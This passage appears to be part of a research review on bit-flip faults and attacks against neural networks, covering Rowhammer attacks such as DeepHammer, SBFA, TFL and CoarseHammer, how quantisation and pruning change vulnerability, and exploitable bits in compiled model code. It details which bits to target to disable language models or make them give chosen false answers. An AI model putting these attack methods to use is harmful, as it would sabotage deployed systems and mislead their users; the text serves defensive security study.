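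The researchers found no clear relation between bit width and the number of flips, but five trials were too few to detect a small one. The 4-bit ResNet-44 alone needed between 14 and 50 flips. The result is consistent with integer formats, where flipping the top bit changes a weight by half the range at any bit width.

The position of the flips mattered more. In VGG-16, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for 20 flips in the last layer. Errors near the input pass through every later layer, which may also explain why pulses at the front of a network did the most harm in the experiment by Breier and colleagues. In residual networks, however, the search tended to spread flips evenly across the layers.

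### What real memory allows

The 2019 simulation let the attacker flip any bit. In real DRAM, only some cells are weak enough to flip, their positions are fixed, and each usually flips in only one direction. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) added these limits to the search. They first mapped the flippable cells of a test machine, then went down the ranking of harmful bits and skipped any that no available cell could flip in the right direction. They also chose at most one bit per four-kilobyte memory page.

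Under these limits, 2 to 24 flips brought each of 12 combinations of 8-bit network and dataset close to chance accuracy. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in the earlier simulation, and ResNet-50 needed 23 instead of 11. The limits of real memory therefore roughly doubled the flips needed for these two networks but did not stop the attack. Some other networks needed far fewer flips, including MobileNet-V2, a compact ImageNet classifier, which needed two.

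Yao and colleagues then carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a computer with DDR3 memory. The live phase always took less than ten minutes, although mapping the weak cells beforehand took hours. The attacker needed the weights and permission to read the model file. The memory was also quite vulnerable: the four-gigabyte module had about 600,000 flippable cells, or roughly 17 per million bits.

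To imitate sturdier memory, the researchers discarded most of the weak cells on their map. With 0.1 per cent of them left, the search still reduced two of four networks to chance accuracy, but it failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights and fills some 66 pages, which leaves few chances for a harmful bit to fall on a weak cell. Unplanned extra flips also reduced the damage, so an attacker who follows a chain of chosen bits depends on hitting only those bits.

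The attacked classifiers put almost every input into one class, so chance accuracy in these experiments can mean that a model gives nearly every input the same answer rather than answering at random. The attacker could also influence which class the model chose. When Yao and colleagues ran the search on images from a single class, 18 flips caused ResNet-20 to assign 99.63 per cent of all test images to that class.

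### Single flips in language models

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found that one bit flip is often enough to make a language model useless, though researchers once expected the redundancy of so many weights to protect it. The search multiplies each weight's gradient by the largest change one flip can make without taking the weight outside its layer's existing range. For a weight of 0.5 in a layer that runs from −1 to 1, this rules out the exponent flip that would produce 32,768 in FP16 but allows a sign flip to −0.5. The limit makes the altered weight harder to spot and avoids the infinities and NaNs that can halt the program.

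Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. In BF16 models, one flip brought accuracy below chance in all 14 combinations of model and task. When they attacked only the integer weights of INT8 models, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14, and the other three took between three and seven flips. When they could attack everything in the INT8 model, including the biases and normalisation weights that the quantisation software had left in floating point, one flip was again enough in all 14.

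Quantisation reduced the number of dangerous bits, but an attacker who can choose the bit needs only one. On MMLU, the search found between 8 and 53 bits in each BF16 model, any one of which could ruin it. Among the integer weights, it found two in each of six models and none in the seventh. These counts are minimums, since each search tested only its 100 most promising candidates, and the results are the best of three runs scored on 100 questions.

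Gemma 3 was the only model with no dangerous bits among its integer weights. On MMLU, the search found 22 such bits in the BF16 version, and also 22 in the INT8 version when it could target every tensor. The equal counts suggest, but do not prove, that the dangerous bits were in the tensors that were not quantised.

Most of the attacked models scored zero on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent, because they had stopped producing usable answers. An operator would soon notice this, so Xu and colleagues looked for flips that make a language model wrong but still readable. Their loss lowers the probability of the important words in the model's correct answers and penalises text to which the model assigns a low probability. In QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion INT8 weights, 50 flips reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 94.7 to 9.1 per cent. A smaller model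 attacked in the same way stated in an ordinary English sentence that Mauna Kea is the world's tallest mountain.

The attacked models may be easier to detect than that example suggests. QwQ-32B's naturalness score from GPT-4o fell from 83.8 to 61.2 out of 100 on the same problems after the attack. GPT-4o's instructions allowed scores of 60 to 80 for text with clear grammatical errors or even no meaning, so a score of 61 does not guarantee fluent writing.

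Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tried a narrower attack that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. In their example, the attacked model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. Their search favours flips that make the wanted words more likely and penalises harm to other text. They report success with fewer than 50 flips and far less collateral damage than earlier attacks. They expect INT8 models to need more flips than BF16 ones, because a flip cannot push an INT8 weight outside its fixed range.

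### Why the sign bit matters more in integers

The best bit for an attacker to flip depends on how the format represents negative numbers. In INT8 at a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit turns a weight of 0.02 into −1.26. In a floating-point format, the top bit is the sign bit, so flipping it only turns 0.02 into −0.02.

Xu and colleagues found this difference in FP4, a four-bit floating-point format. Flipping the top bit, which holds the sign, in 500 weights had no noticeable effect, but 40 flips did severe damage when they chose the bit that changed each weight's value most. In the version they attacked, one such flip turns a code for 0 into a code for 8. Guo and colleagues cite a similar result for FP32, in which a model with 1.8 billion weights still scored 94 per cent on SST-2 after 500 sign flips. Converting a model from floating point to two's complement integers therefore removes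 the exponent bits but makes flipping a sign bit much more harmful.

Sign bits are also good targets for an attacker who has no test data and so cannot compute gradients. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack, CoarseHammer, with others including B3FA, which flips the sign bits of the largest weights in selected convolution filters. B3FA still requires the attacker to know most of the weight bits, whereas CoarseHammer requires neither weights nor data.

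| Study and target | Format | What the attacker must know | Flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | INT8 | weights, sample images | 13 | accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2% |
| Yao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | INT8 | weights, sample images, map of weak memory cells | 24 | accuracy from 69.5% to 0.19% |
| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA*, seven language models | BF16 | weights, sample questions | 1 | below chance in all 14 cases |
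| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA*, the same models | INT8 weights only | weights, sample questions | 1 in 11 cases, 3 to 7 in the others | below chance in all 14 cases |
| Xu and colleagues, QwQ-32B | INT8 | weights, sample questions | 50 | GSM8K from 94.7% to 9.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, QwQ-32B | FP4 | weights, sample questions | 100 | GSM8K from 93.3% to 9.8% |
| Guo and colleagues, *TFL*, several language models | floating point and INT8 | weights, chosen prompts | under 50 | chosen wrong answers |
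| Abumandour and colleagues, ten models | 8-bit weights, wider biases and normalisation weights | architecture | median of 24 or fewer in successful runs | chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks and definitions of success differ. Most of the figures come from flips made in software. The studies of SBFA and SilentStriker report no test on physical memory, where an attacker would need each chosen bit to be stored in a weak cell.

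### The tensors that stay wide

CoarseHammer targets the high-precision tensors of a quantised model, which include its biases. Biases are added directly to a layer's running sum, so they must use the same units as the sum, the weight scale times the input scale. With the earlier scales, that is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, so a bias of 0.5 becomes 5,000, far too large for 8 bits. Storing it more coarsely would shift every output of its channel by the same rounding error, and these errors do not average out. A network has few biases, so giving each one 32 bits takes little memory.

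Those 32 bits cover a far wider range of values than a bias needs. Flipping bit k changes the bias by s × 2^k, where s is the scale of the running sum. For example, the layer's output might have a scale of 0.04 and cover 0 to 10.2.

- Flipping any of the lowest nine bits (0 to 8) changes the bias by at most 0.026, less than one step of the output.
- Flipping any of the next eight bits (9 to 16) changes it by between 0.05 and 6.6.
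- Flipping any of the top 15 bits (17 to 31) changes it by at least 13.1, more than the entire output range.

In the last case the channel sticks at its highest or lowest value almost regardless of the image, so an attacker who flips a random bit of this bias has a nearly even chance of disabling the channel. By contrast, the worst flip in one of the layer's INT8 weights changes that weight by 0.64. This shifts the sum by at most 3.3, where the matching input is at its maximum of 5.1.

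Normalisation weights in language models are kept in wide number formats for similar reasons. They rescale the activations between layers, and the calculations around them are sensitive to rounding. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers, store these weights in 32-bit floating point. Flips in their exponent bits therefore remain as dangerous as before when the rest of the model is quantised.

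Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit of one tensor at a time in six quantised image and speech classifiers, with 200 trials per tensor. They recorded how far each flip moved the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The expected squared change was 65 to 12,000 times larger for the median bias tensor than for the median INT8 weight tensor. Taking the square root, the typical change was about 8 to 110 times larger.

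Errors from flips in high-precision tensors also spread further. In ResNet18, a random flip in a high-precision tensor changed a median of 54 per cent of the activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1 per cent for a flip in an INT8 tensor. The median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for flips in high-precision tensors and zero for flips in INT8 tensors. In four quantised language models, single flips also did more damage in the high-precision tensors than in the quantised weights.

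This explains how a model can be robust to random flips and yet easy to attack. INT8 tensors hold between 90.3 and 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits in the six classifiers, and 8-bit weights hold more than 99.96 per cent in the language models, so a random flip nearly always lands in one of them. But quantisation moves the weak point into the model's smallest arrays, and an attacker who can choose which tensor to hit can target those.

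Lowering the precision of the weights further does not help, because it leaves the wide tensors unchanged. CoarseHammer reduced ResNet8 and ResNet18 with 6-bit and 4-bit weights to chance accuracy in 94.6 to 98.7 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 96 per cent of runs on GGUF versions of Llama-3.2-3B with weights of about six and four bits. The attack does not target the scales, each of which covers a block of consecutive weights in GGUF files.

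### CoarseHammer with ideal, simulated and real memory

The attacker in this study shares a machine with the model and knows its architecture, including the size and type of each tensor, but not its weights. That is enough to locate the biases and normalisation weights, and the attacker accepts a flip in any bit of those parameters. A run counts as successful once the model is no more accurate than one that always predicts the most common class in the test set.

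Abumandour and colleagues first assumed ideal placement, in which every attempted flip succeeds. They drew bits at random from the wide tensors, up to 32 for each classifier and 64 for each language model. Each of the six classifiers fell to chance accuracy in at least 89.8 per cent of runs, and each of the four language models did so in at least 81.5 per cent. In runs where the attack succeeded, the hardest classifier to break, ResNet50, took a median of 14 flips, and the hardest language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took 24.

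When the researchers instead flipped 64 bits chosen at random from the whole model, the median accuracy of five classifiers barely changed, and the language models fell to chance in at most 12.5 per cent of runs. The exception was DS-CNN, a tiny speech classifier, which fell to chance in 33.4 per cent of runs. Wide tensors hold 9.7 per cent of its parameter bits. Quantisation may therefore protect very small models less, because biases take up a larger share of their memory.

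Attacking the wide tensors at random sometimes took fewer flips than a gradient search among the weights. On four of the classifiers, progressive bit search needed 6 to 19 flips, while the median successful CoarseHammer run needed 2 to 4. This gap has more to do with which values each attack could flip than with what the attacker knew. The search could choose only among quantised weights, but an attacker who knew all the parameters could search the wide tensors too, as Guo and colleagues did for language models.

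CoarseHammer also works against a model that is still being trained. In another software test, the owner continued to train the six classifiers for 50 passes through the data while the attacker flipped up to four bits before each pass. Training changed as many as 40 per cent of the INT8 weights, which would have made a list of harmful weight bits out of date, but the wide tensors kept the same size and type. Accuracy fell to chance in every run on four of the classifiers, in 92 per cent of runs on ResNet18, and in 44 per cent of runs on ResNet50, where training repaired some of the damage between flips.

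Assuming ideal placement ignores how few memory cells can flip, and the attacker's freedom to use any bit matters most when that scarcity is taken into account. One gibibyte of memory contains about 8.6 billion bits, so if 0.01 per million can flip, there are 86 flippable cells. A page has 32,768 bit positions. To flip one particular bit of a model, the attacker needs a flippable cell at the same position within a page as that bit. The probability that at least one of the 86 is there is about 86/32,768, or 0.0026.

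An attacker who can use any bit of the target tensors has a probability of at least 0.948 of finding a cell at a useful position in each of the six classifiers. The lowest value corresponds to an average of about 1,130 target bits (some 35 biases) in each page that holds any. The expected number of cells at a useful position is then 86 × 1,130/32,768, or about three, so there is a roughly 5 per cent chance of none. The probability that a chain of 28 exact bits would fit is about 2 × 10^−113. In another study, a gradient search on ResNet-20 needed a chain of that length on average.

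These calculations assume that weak cells occur independently and that the attacker can put any target page on any suitable piece of memory. They also give the chance of landing at least one flip, which is easier than ruining the model. To estimate the chance of success, Abumandour and colleagues simulated 400 memories for each classifier at each of several densities of weak cells, from 0.01 to 10 per million bits. The highest of these densities is below the median of 33 per million that other researchers measured on 40 DDR4 modules, though the least vulnerable module had only 0.11.

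At the lowest density, CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the network, while progressive bit search, DeepHammer and B3FA never did. Even with 90 per cent of the weight bits known in advance, B3FA did not reduce any model's accuracy by a tenth. DeepHammer landed more flips than CoarseHammer at the two lowest densities, but its flips hit quantised weights, where each did less harm. When success was defined as a loss of at least one tenth of the original accuracy, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of the 24 combinations of network and density.

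The last test used a desktop computer with current software and memory with built-in Rowhammer protection. The attacker could not read the model file or control the randomised addresses where the program stored its tensors. The table gives the outcome when the attacker used 16 pages of memory with known weak cells.

| Model | Accuracy before | Mean flips landed | Median accuracy after | Chance accuracy |
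|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 2.7 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 11.7 | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 9.7 | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 3.9 | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 2.8 | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 66.3 | 25.0% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 64.2 | 25.0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 66.9 | 25.0% | 25% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 67.0 | 25.0% | 25% |

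The language models received far more flips because their normalisation tensors fill whole pages, so nearly every weak cell under them hits a target. A small classifier's biases occupy only part of a page. With four pages of weak memory instead of 16, fewer than half of the attempts on ResNet8 and DS-CNN landed any flips. Stray flips crashed the program in less than 3 per cent of attempts on the classifiers in the table and never on the language models.

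The desktop results do not confirm the simulation at its lowest density, 0.01 weak cells per million bits. A gibibyte of memory at that density would contain only 86 weak cells, but on the desktop, an average of 449 flips landed in Phi-4-Mini with 128 pages of weak memory. The desktop's memory must have been several times more vulnerable than the simulated memory, and probably much more.

This version of the attack works only if the biases or normalisation weights are stored in DRAM that another program can disturb, so it doesn't affect an accelerator that keeps them in on-chip memory. However, Abumandour and colleagues point out that other researchers have caused faults in on-chip memory with lasers and from neighbouring circuits on a shared FPGA.

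## Does pruning make a model more or less sensitive to faults?

Pruning usually makes each fault more harmful, because fewer of the remaining weights are redundant. But it also reduces the number of bits that accidental faults can hit and, on suitable hardware, how long those bits are exposed. Studies of pruned networks disagree largely because some measure the harm per fault, while others measure failures per image or over a whole mission.

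For rare, independent faults, one relation connects these measures:

expected failures = fault rate per bit and second × exposed bits × exposure time × probability that a fault causes a failure

If pruning halves the bits and the time but doubles the chance that a fault causes a failure, expected failures halve, because ½ × ½ × 2 = ½.

The INT8 classifier described at the start, which has 618,880 weight bits, provides a numerical example. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites a rate for SRAM at ground level equivalent to 1.33 × 10^−15 flips per bit per second. The table assumes that 10,000 devices run the unpruned model all year, and that 1 per cent of flips cause a failure before pruning and 2 per cent after.

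| | Original | Pruned, memory off when idle | Pruned, weights always in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed bits per device | 618,880 | 309,440 | 309,440 |
| Hours of exposure per device | 8,760 | 4,380 | 8,760 |
| Expected flips, all devices | 260 | 65 | 130 |
| Flips that cause a failure | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected failures per year | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The benefit disappears in the last column because weights that stay in memory between images can flip at any time, however fast inference is. Faster inference does help with faults in the registers of a processing element, which matter only while the chip is computing.

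The effect of packing weights together in memory also depends on the measure. A 4-bit weight stored in its own byte leaves four padding bits, where flips do no harm. *SPINE* (2026), which profiles accumulated flips in quantised networks on microcontrollers, reports that packing lowers resilience because it removes this padding. With two weights in each byte, a flip is twice as likely to hit a useful bit. But the weights also take up half as many bits, so at a fixed flip rate per bit, useful bits flip as often as before.

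### Removing whole channels

In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for spacecraft, where radiation flips bits. They trained ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images labelled by land use. They pruned each network in ten steps, each time removing 14.9 per cent of the remaining channels and retraining, until a fifth of the channels were left. They converted the models to 8-bit arithmetic and injected 102,600 faults into each model at every stage, one random bit flip per inference.

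Vinck and colleagues flipped bits in a simulated processing element, which held 8-bit inputs, weights and outputs, a 32-bit bias and a 32-bit running sum. They assumed that the main memory had an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to detect or repair a limited number of flips.

As the networks shrank, a flip became more likely to change the predicted class, but the smallest versions needed less than 20 per cent of the original operations, which left less time for flips to occur. To combine the two effects, the researchers assumed an accelerator that performs a billion multiply-accumulate operations per second, suffers one flip per hour when fully busy, and has to process ten images per second. Under these assumptions, MobileNetV2's failure rate fell slightly and ResNet-18's stayed roughly level, which implies that each flip in ResNet-18 had become about five times as likely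 to change the answer. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

MobileNetV2 also had a failure rate two to three times lower than ResNet-18's. Vinck and colleagues attribute this to its many lightweight channels, which spread information widely even though the network does less arithmetic. A network with few operations can therefore still have substantial redundancy.

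The failure rate stays level only because the workload is fixed at ten images per second. A pruned network finishes its work sooner and leaves the accelerator idle for longer, and in this model flips during idle time do no harm. If the operator used the spare time to process more images, as many flips would occur as before, but each would be more harmful. ResNet-18's failures per hour would then rise about fivefold, although its failures per image would stay the same.

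Vinck and colleagues conclude that designers can optimise for efficiency without compromising reliability. Their experiment supports this for brief computation errors in a system with protected memory, but it did not test bit flips that persist in stored weights. They also warn that a radiation fault can cause a confident wrong answer on an easy image, so a low average failure rate may not be enough for safety-critical use.

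Designers can also use some of the time saved by pruning to protect the network. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024) describes a pruning method that accounts for parameter vulnerability. The pruned networks, with protection added, ran up to 24 per cent faster than protected networks without pruning.

### Flips in the stored parameters

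Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested faults in the stored parameters of a U-Net that assigns one of six classes, such as road or vegetation, to every pixel of a driving scene. Structured pruning removed 99 per cent of the network's 31.14 million parameters and 75 per cent of its operations, with almost no loss of accuracy. They then injected 1,550 single-bit flips into each of 100 groups of FP32 parameters and counted the pixels whose class changed. They restricted the main campaign to the sign bit, the exponent bits and the three highest fraction bits.

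The unpruned network withstood these flips better than the pruned one. In the half of the network nearest the input, the error rate rose most in the layers that had lost the most channels. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues explain that pruning had removed many irrelevant weights, so a flip in the pruned network was more likely to hit a weight that mattered.

By contrast, pruning hardly changed the final layer's sensitivity to faults. This layer has one bias for each class. If the top exponent bit of a positive bias flips, the network assigns that class to every pixel, and if the bias is negative, the network never assigns that class. The researchers used the class frequencies to predict an average error of 37.29 per cent before pruning and 37.24 per cent after. They measured 34 and 32 per cent.

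A companion study, *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), identifies parameters with magnitudes between 1 and 2 as vulnerable because they become NaNs in FP32 if their top exponent bit flips. Channel pruning mainly removes values near zero, so a larger share of the remaining values falls in this range.

A NaN usually spreads through the rest of the network, but the software can affect whether it does. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues note that their program treats a comparison with a NaN as false. If the code for the larger of two numbers returns *a* when *a > b* and *b* otherwise, it discards a NaN in place of *a* but returns one in place of *b*. Functions such as ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, can therefore hide or pass on the same fault depending on how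 a programmer wrote them.

The U-Net's most sensitive parameters were its batch normalisation weights, many of which were close to 1. Folding the batch normalisation layers into the preceding convolutions removed those weights but made some convolution biases larger. In the unpruned network's first layer, all 32 biases were between −1 and 1 before folding. Afterwards, eight had magnitudes between 1 and 2, and nine had magnitudes above 2. Bit flips in the convolution biases caused more errors after folding, both with and without pruning.

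The companion study compared three versions of the U-Net, each with a different activation function (a function, such as ReLU, that a network applies after each layer). Bit flips did more harm after pruning in all three. The increase was larger in the two versions that had lost 70 and 75 per cent of their operations than in the one that had lost 52 per cent.

These averages are not the probability used in the failure-rate relation, because the researchers injected the same number of flips into every group, whether it held 32 biases or more than a million weights. Accidental flips hit each group in proportion to its number of bits. Most of the unpruned U-Net's parameters are in its deepest layers, which contributed almost nothing to the output, so the unpruned network probably tolerates a random flip better than the averages suggest. But it also has a hundred times as many bits to hit, and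 the experiments do not establish which effect is larger. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models usually suffer fewer flips, and that the circuit design and the chosen device also matter.

### Removing individual weights

Unstructured pruning reduces exposure only if the system stores the weights in a compressed format or skips the zeros, and many simple accelerators do neither.

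Pruned weights that stay in memory as zeros can still have their bits flipped. In INT8, flipping the top bit of a zero gives −128, which is as large a change as for any other weight. In FP32, a zero's exponent bits are all zero, so the worst single flip turns it into 2. The same flip turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36. Setting small FP32 weights to zero can therefore make random flips less dangerous even when it saves no memory.

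In *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, Guillemé, Kritikakou and colleagues (2025) found that more aggressive pruning made networks with fixed-point weights more sensitive to faults. According to Vinck and colleagues, this work removed individual connections and measured the effect of one fault per inference. They contrast it with a 2020 study by Goldstein and colleagues, who accounted for the fewer computations in smaller models and concluded that pruning can improve reliability. Both findings can be true, because pruning can make each fault more harmful and still reduce the total number of failures.

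Guillemé and colleagues used statistical fault injection, which estimates a failure rate from a random sample of faults because testing every possible fault would take too long. The U-Net researchers give the usual formula for the sample size:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² × p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, t a constant set by the confidence level, and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. For a margin of 2.5 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence (t = 1.96) and the most cautious value of p, 0.5, the required sample size n never exceeds 1,537, however large the network, so 1,550 flips per group were enough. A sample this size estimates an average well, but if only a few bits among millions are catastrophic, it will probably miss them.

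Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found that unstructured pruning had no consistent effect on sensitivity to faults. They trained a three-layer digit classifier partly on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), then removed between 20 and 80 per cent of its weights and retrained it. To simulate faults, they set randomly chosen remaining weights to zero.

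When 40 per cent of the surviving weights were faulty, average accuracy on unaltered images was 70 per cent without pruning, 94 per cent with 40 per cent pruning and 72 per cent with 80 per cent pruning. The five unpruned runs had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so these averages are too uncertain to rank the pruning levels. When 80 per cent of the surviving weights were faulty, every version's accuracy fell close to chance. Adversarial training made the unpruned network less tolerant of faults.

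The comparison also favoured the pruned networks, because the researchers set the number of faults as a share of the surviving weights. After 80 per cent pruning, a 40 per cent fault rate disables only 8 per cent of the original weights. A weight stuck at zero is also a mild fault, since pruning deliberately sets weights to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about flips that make a weight very large.

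### Pruning combined with quantisation

Ribes and colleagues tested pruning and quantisation together on three small image classifiers. They removed about 88 to 90 per cent of the weights and flipped random bits in the remaining weights and biases. In floating-point versions, with or without pruning, a flip reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. In quantised versions, the loss could be much larger. The table gives the average accuracy loss from one flip in the 8-bit weights of CaffeNet, a classifier for small colour images, over 1,000 trials per layer.

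| Layer | Loss, quantised only | Loss, quantised and pruned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.36 points | 4.66 points | 12.9 times |
| Second convolution | 7.31 points | 14.91 points | 2.0 times |
| Third convolution | 7.31 points | 13.15 points | 1.8 times |
| Final layer | 10.39 points | 40.50 points | 3.9 times |

Pruning left 11.7 per cent of CaffeNet's weights, which reduced the number of weight bits that a fault could hit by a factor of about 8.5. If every layer lost the same proportion of its weights and the exposure time did not change, the expected accuracy loss from accidental bit flips would rise in the first convolution and fall in the other three layers. This estimate leaves out the extra data that a sparse format needs to locate the remaining weights.

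Such large losses in quantised networks are surprising, given that most of the evidence above suggests integers tolerate random flips better than floating point does. Ribes and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they suggest that FP32's extra bits make a random flip less likely to hit the exponent bits that matter most. That could explain the small floating-point losses, but not why a random flip in an 8-bit weight caused an average loss of 40 points.

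By contrast, after the pruned U-Net was quantised to 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases, only the biases of its ReLU version were sensitive to bit flips. This agrees with the findings on high-precision tensors in unpruned models.

Structured pruning also makes biases a larger part of a quantised model. Halving a layer's input and output channels leaves a quarter of its weights but half of its biases. In a 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, this raises the biases' share of the bits from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. A random bit flip in the pruned layer is therefore twice as likely to hit a bias, although the layer has fewer bits overall.

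Ribes and colleagues compressed the networks further by storing each surviving weight as an index into a short list of shared values, called a codebook. They assumed the codebook itself was protected. Flipping an index bit in the pruned and quantised CaffeNet lowered accuracy by up to 13.56 points on average. In the final layer, the drop was only 3.42 points, compared with 40.50 without the codebook. A faulty index can only select another value on the list, which may be why the drop was smaller there.

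### Faults in the data that locate weights

The index data in a sparse format determines a weight's position, unlike a codebook index, which selects its value. If a format stores a surviving weight with its position, 3 (0011 in binary), flipping the position's top bit changes it to 11 (1011), and the chip multiplies the correct weight by the wrong input.

A format that marks each position with one bit can be more fragile. If a mark flips from 0 to 1, the decoder puts a stored weight where there should be a zero. Each later nonzero position then receives the weight meant for the nonzero position after it, until the decoder restarts its count. In the half-pruned classifier described at the start, these marks make up a fifth of the stored bits.

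*SparseBFA* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2022) presents an attack on position data. The attack repeatedly searches for the position bit whose flip would raise the model's loss most. Such a flip rewires a connection without changing the weight's value, so a defence that only checks for unusual weight values would miss it.

Random faults in position data did much less harm when Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2022) tested them with *enpheeph*, a software tool for injecting faults. They converted each layer's outputs to a sparse format, flipped bits in the positions, and converted the outputs back. Accuracy varied within a range of about 20 per cent for the VGG11 network and somewhat less for ResNet-18, even at very high fault rates. But the test covered the positions of activations, not weights, and the researchers say more experiments are needed.

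Ribes and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about misplaced weights by swapping random pairs of surviving weights, which leaves the values correct but in the wrong places. In the pruned and quantised CaffeNet, a swap lowered accuracy by at most 0.55 points on average. However, a flipped mark can displace many more weights than the two moved by a swap.

Memory designers also have to consider these faults. Pentecost and colleagues (2019) developed MaxNVM, a method for storing pruned weights in memory that packs several bits into each cell, which makes it more prone to faults. They chose the sparse format and the storage density together because density affects how reliably the memory holds its data. There is still little evidence on index faults compared with faults in weight values.

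### When an attacker chooses the fault

Accidental faults land at random, so a smaller model has fewer of them. But if an attacker can choose which bit to target and one harmful bit survives pruning, removing a million harmless ones offers no protection. It also leaves the attacker fewer bits to search.

A shorter running time also does little to protect the model. An attacker can flip a bit in a stored weight before inference starts. A shorter calculation is harder to disturb while it runs, but an attacker who controls when inference starts can time the fault or keep trying.

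The experimental evidence is consistent with this. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an earlier study of defences in which pruning did not help against bit-flip attacks, but increasing the network's capacity did.

Pruning can still make a Rowhammer attack harder, because the attacker needs a weak memory cell that stores a useful bit. In FP32, the U-Net fills about 30,400 four-kilobyte pages before pruning and about 320 after, so the pruned model is likely to occupy far fewer weak cells. The small ResNet-20 was similarly protected when Yao and colleagues made weak cells scarce. The advantage depends on how vulnerable the memory is, and it disappears if the attacker can place the model's few pages on cells already known to flip.

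## What new fault targets do compiled code, GPU memory and caches create?

Compiling a model and loading it into a device's memory give an attacker targets other than the weights. These include the machine code that runs the layers, the tables that translate memory addresses, and the intermediate results a server keeps for later requests. A fault in any of them can change the model's answers even when every stored weight is correct.

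### When a model's structure becomes machine code

A general framework such as PyTorch reads a description of the network and calls ready-made routines for each operation, so the model is mostly data. A deep-learning compiler turns the network into an executable program, with loops and address calculations written for those particular layers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, studied the effects of bit flips in that code.

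The researchers built 16 executables with two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow. Fifteen were ten-class image classifiers, three of them quantised, and one generated images. They called a bit in a classifier's code vulnerable if flipping it reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, without crashing the program. About 2 per cent of the code bits in the 16 executables met this test or a similar one for the image generator, an average of 16,599 per executable.

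To find out why single flips did so much damage, Chen and colleagues traced 60 cases by hand, all in a small digit classifier. They found four kinds of failure:

- **Wrong address.** Several threads normally share a layer's work, and each writes to its own part of the output. One flip destroyed the instruction that calculated the position, so every thread wrote to the same place.
- **Skipped work.** Each thread checks whether it has anything to do. One flip made the check read the wrong register, so all the threads skipped the layer.
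- **Misaligned data.** One flip moved a write by two bytes. The next read then combined halves of neighbouring numbers, which can produce values as large as 10^8.
- **Misaligned instructions.** Compilers insert instructions that do nothing, as padding. One flip shortened such an instruction, and the processor misread the bytes that followed.

None of these failures requires particular weights, so the same bit is often vulnerable in two executables that share an architecture and a compiler but contain different weights. Chen and colleagues call such bits superbits. For most architectures, about half or more of the vulnerable bits in one executable were also vulnerable in versions trained on two other datasets. The quantised GoogLeNet was an exception, at about 17 per cent.

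An attacker who knows a model's architecture and compiler can use superbits to attack it without knowing its weights. Chen and colleagues trained ten models with the victim's architecture on randomly labelled noise, compiled them, and looked for bits that were vulnerable in all ten. About 70 per cent of these bits also worked on the victim, compared with about 2 per cent of bits chosen at random. The search took 41.4 hours per executable on average, but its results apply to any model with the same structure and compiler.

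The researchers then used Rowhammer on a computer with DDR4 memory to attack nine of the executables, five times each. One flip was enough in 71.1 per cent of the 45 runs, and three or fewer in 95.6 per cent. No run crashed the program. The memory had about eight flippable cells per million bits, well below the DDR4 median of 33, so the attack did not depend on unusually weak memory.

Quantisation changed the number of vulnerable code bits, but not in a consistent direction. The table compares three classifiers of small colour images, all compiled with TVM.

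| Architecture | Code bits, original | Vulnerable, original | Code bits, quantised | Vulnerable, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 311,808 | 8,091 | 728,712 | 15,846 |
| GoogLeNet | 903,408 | 23,136 | 1,384,904 | 11,588 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,317,424 | 35,109 | 2,666,280 | 13,944 |

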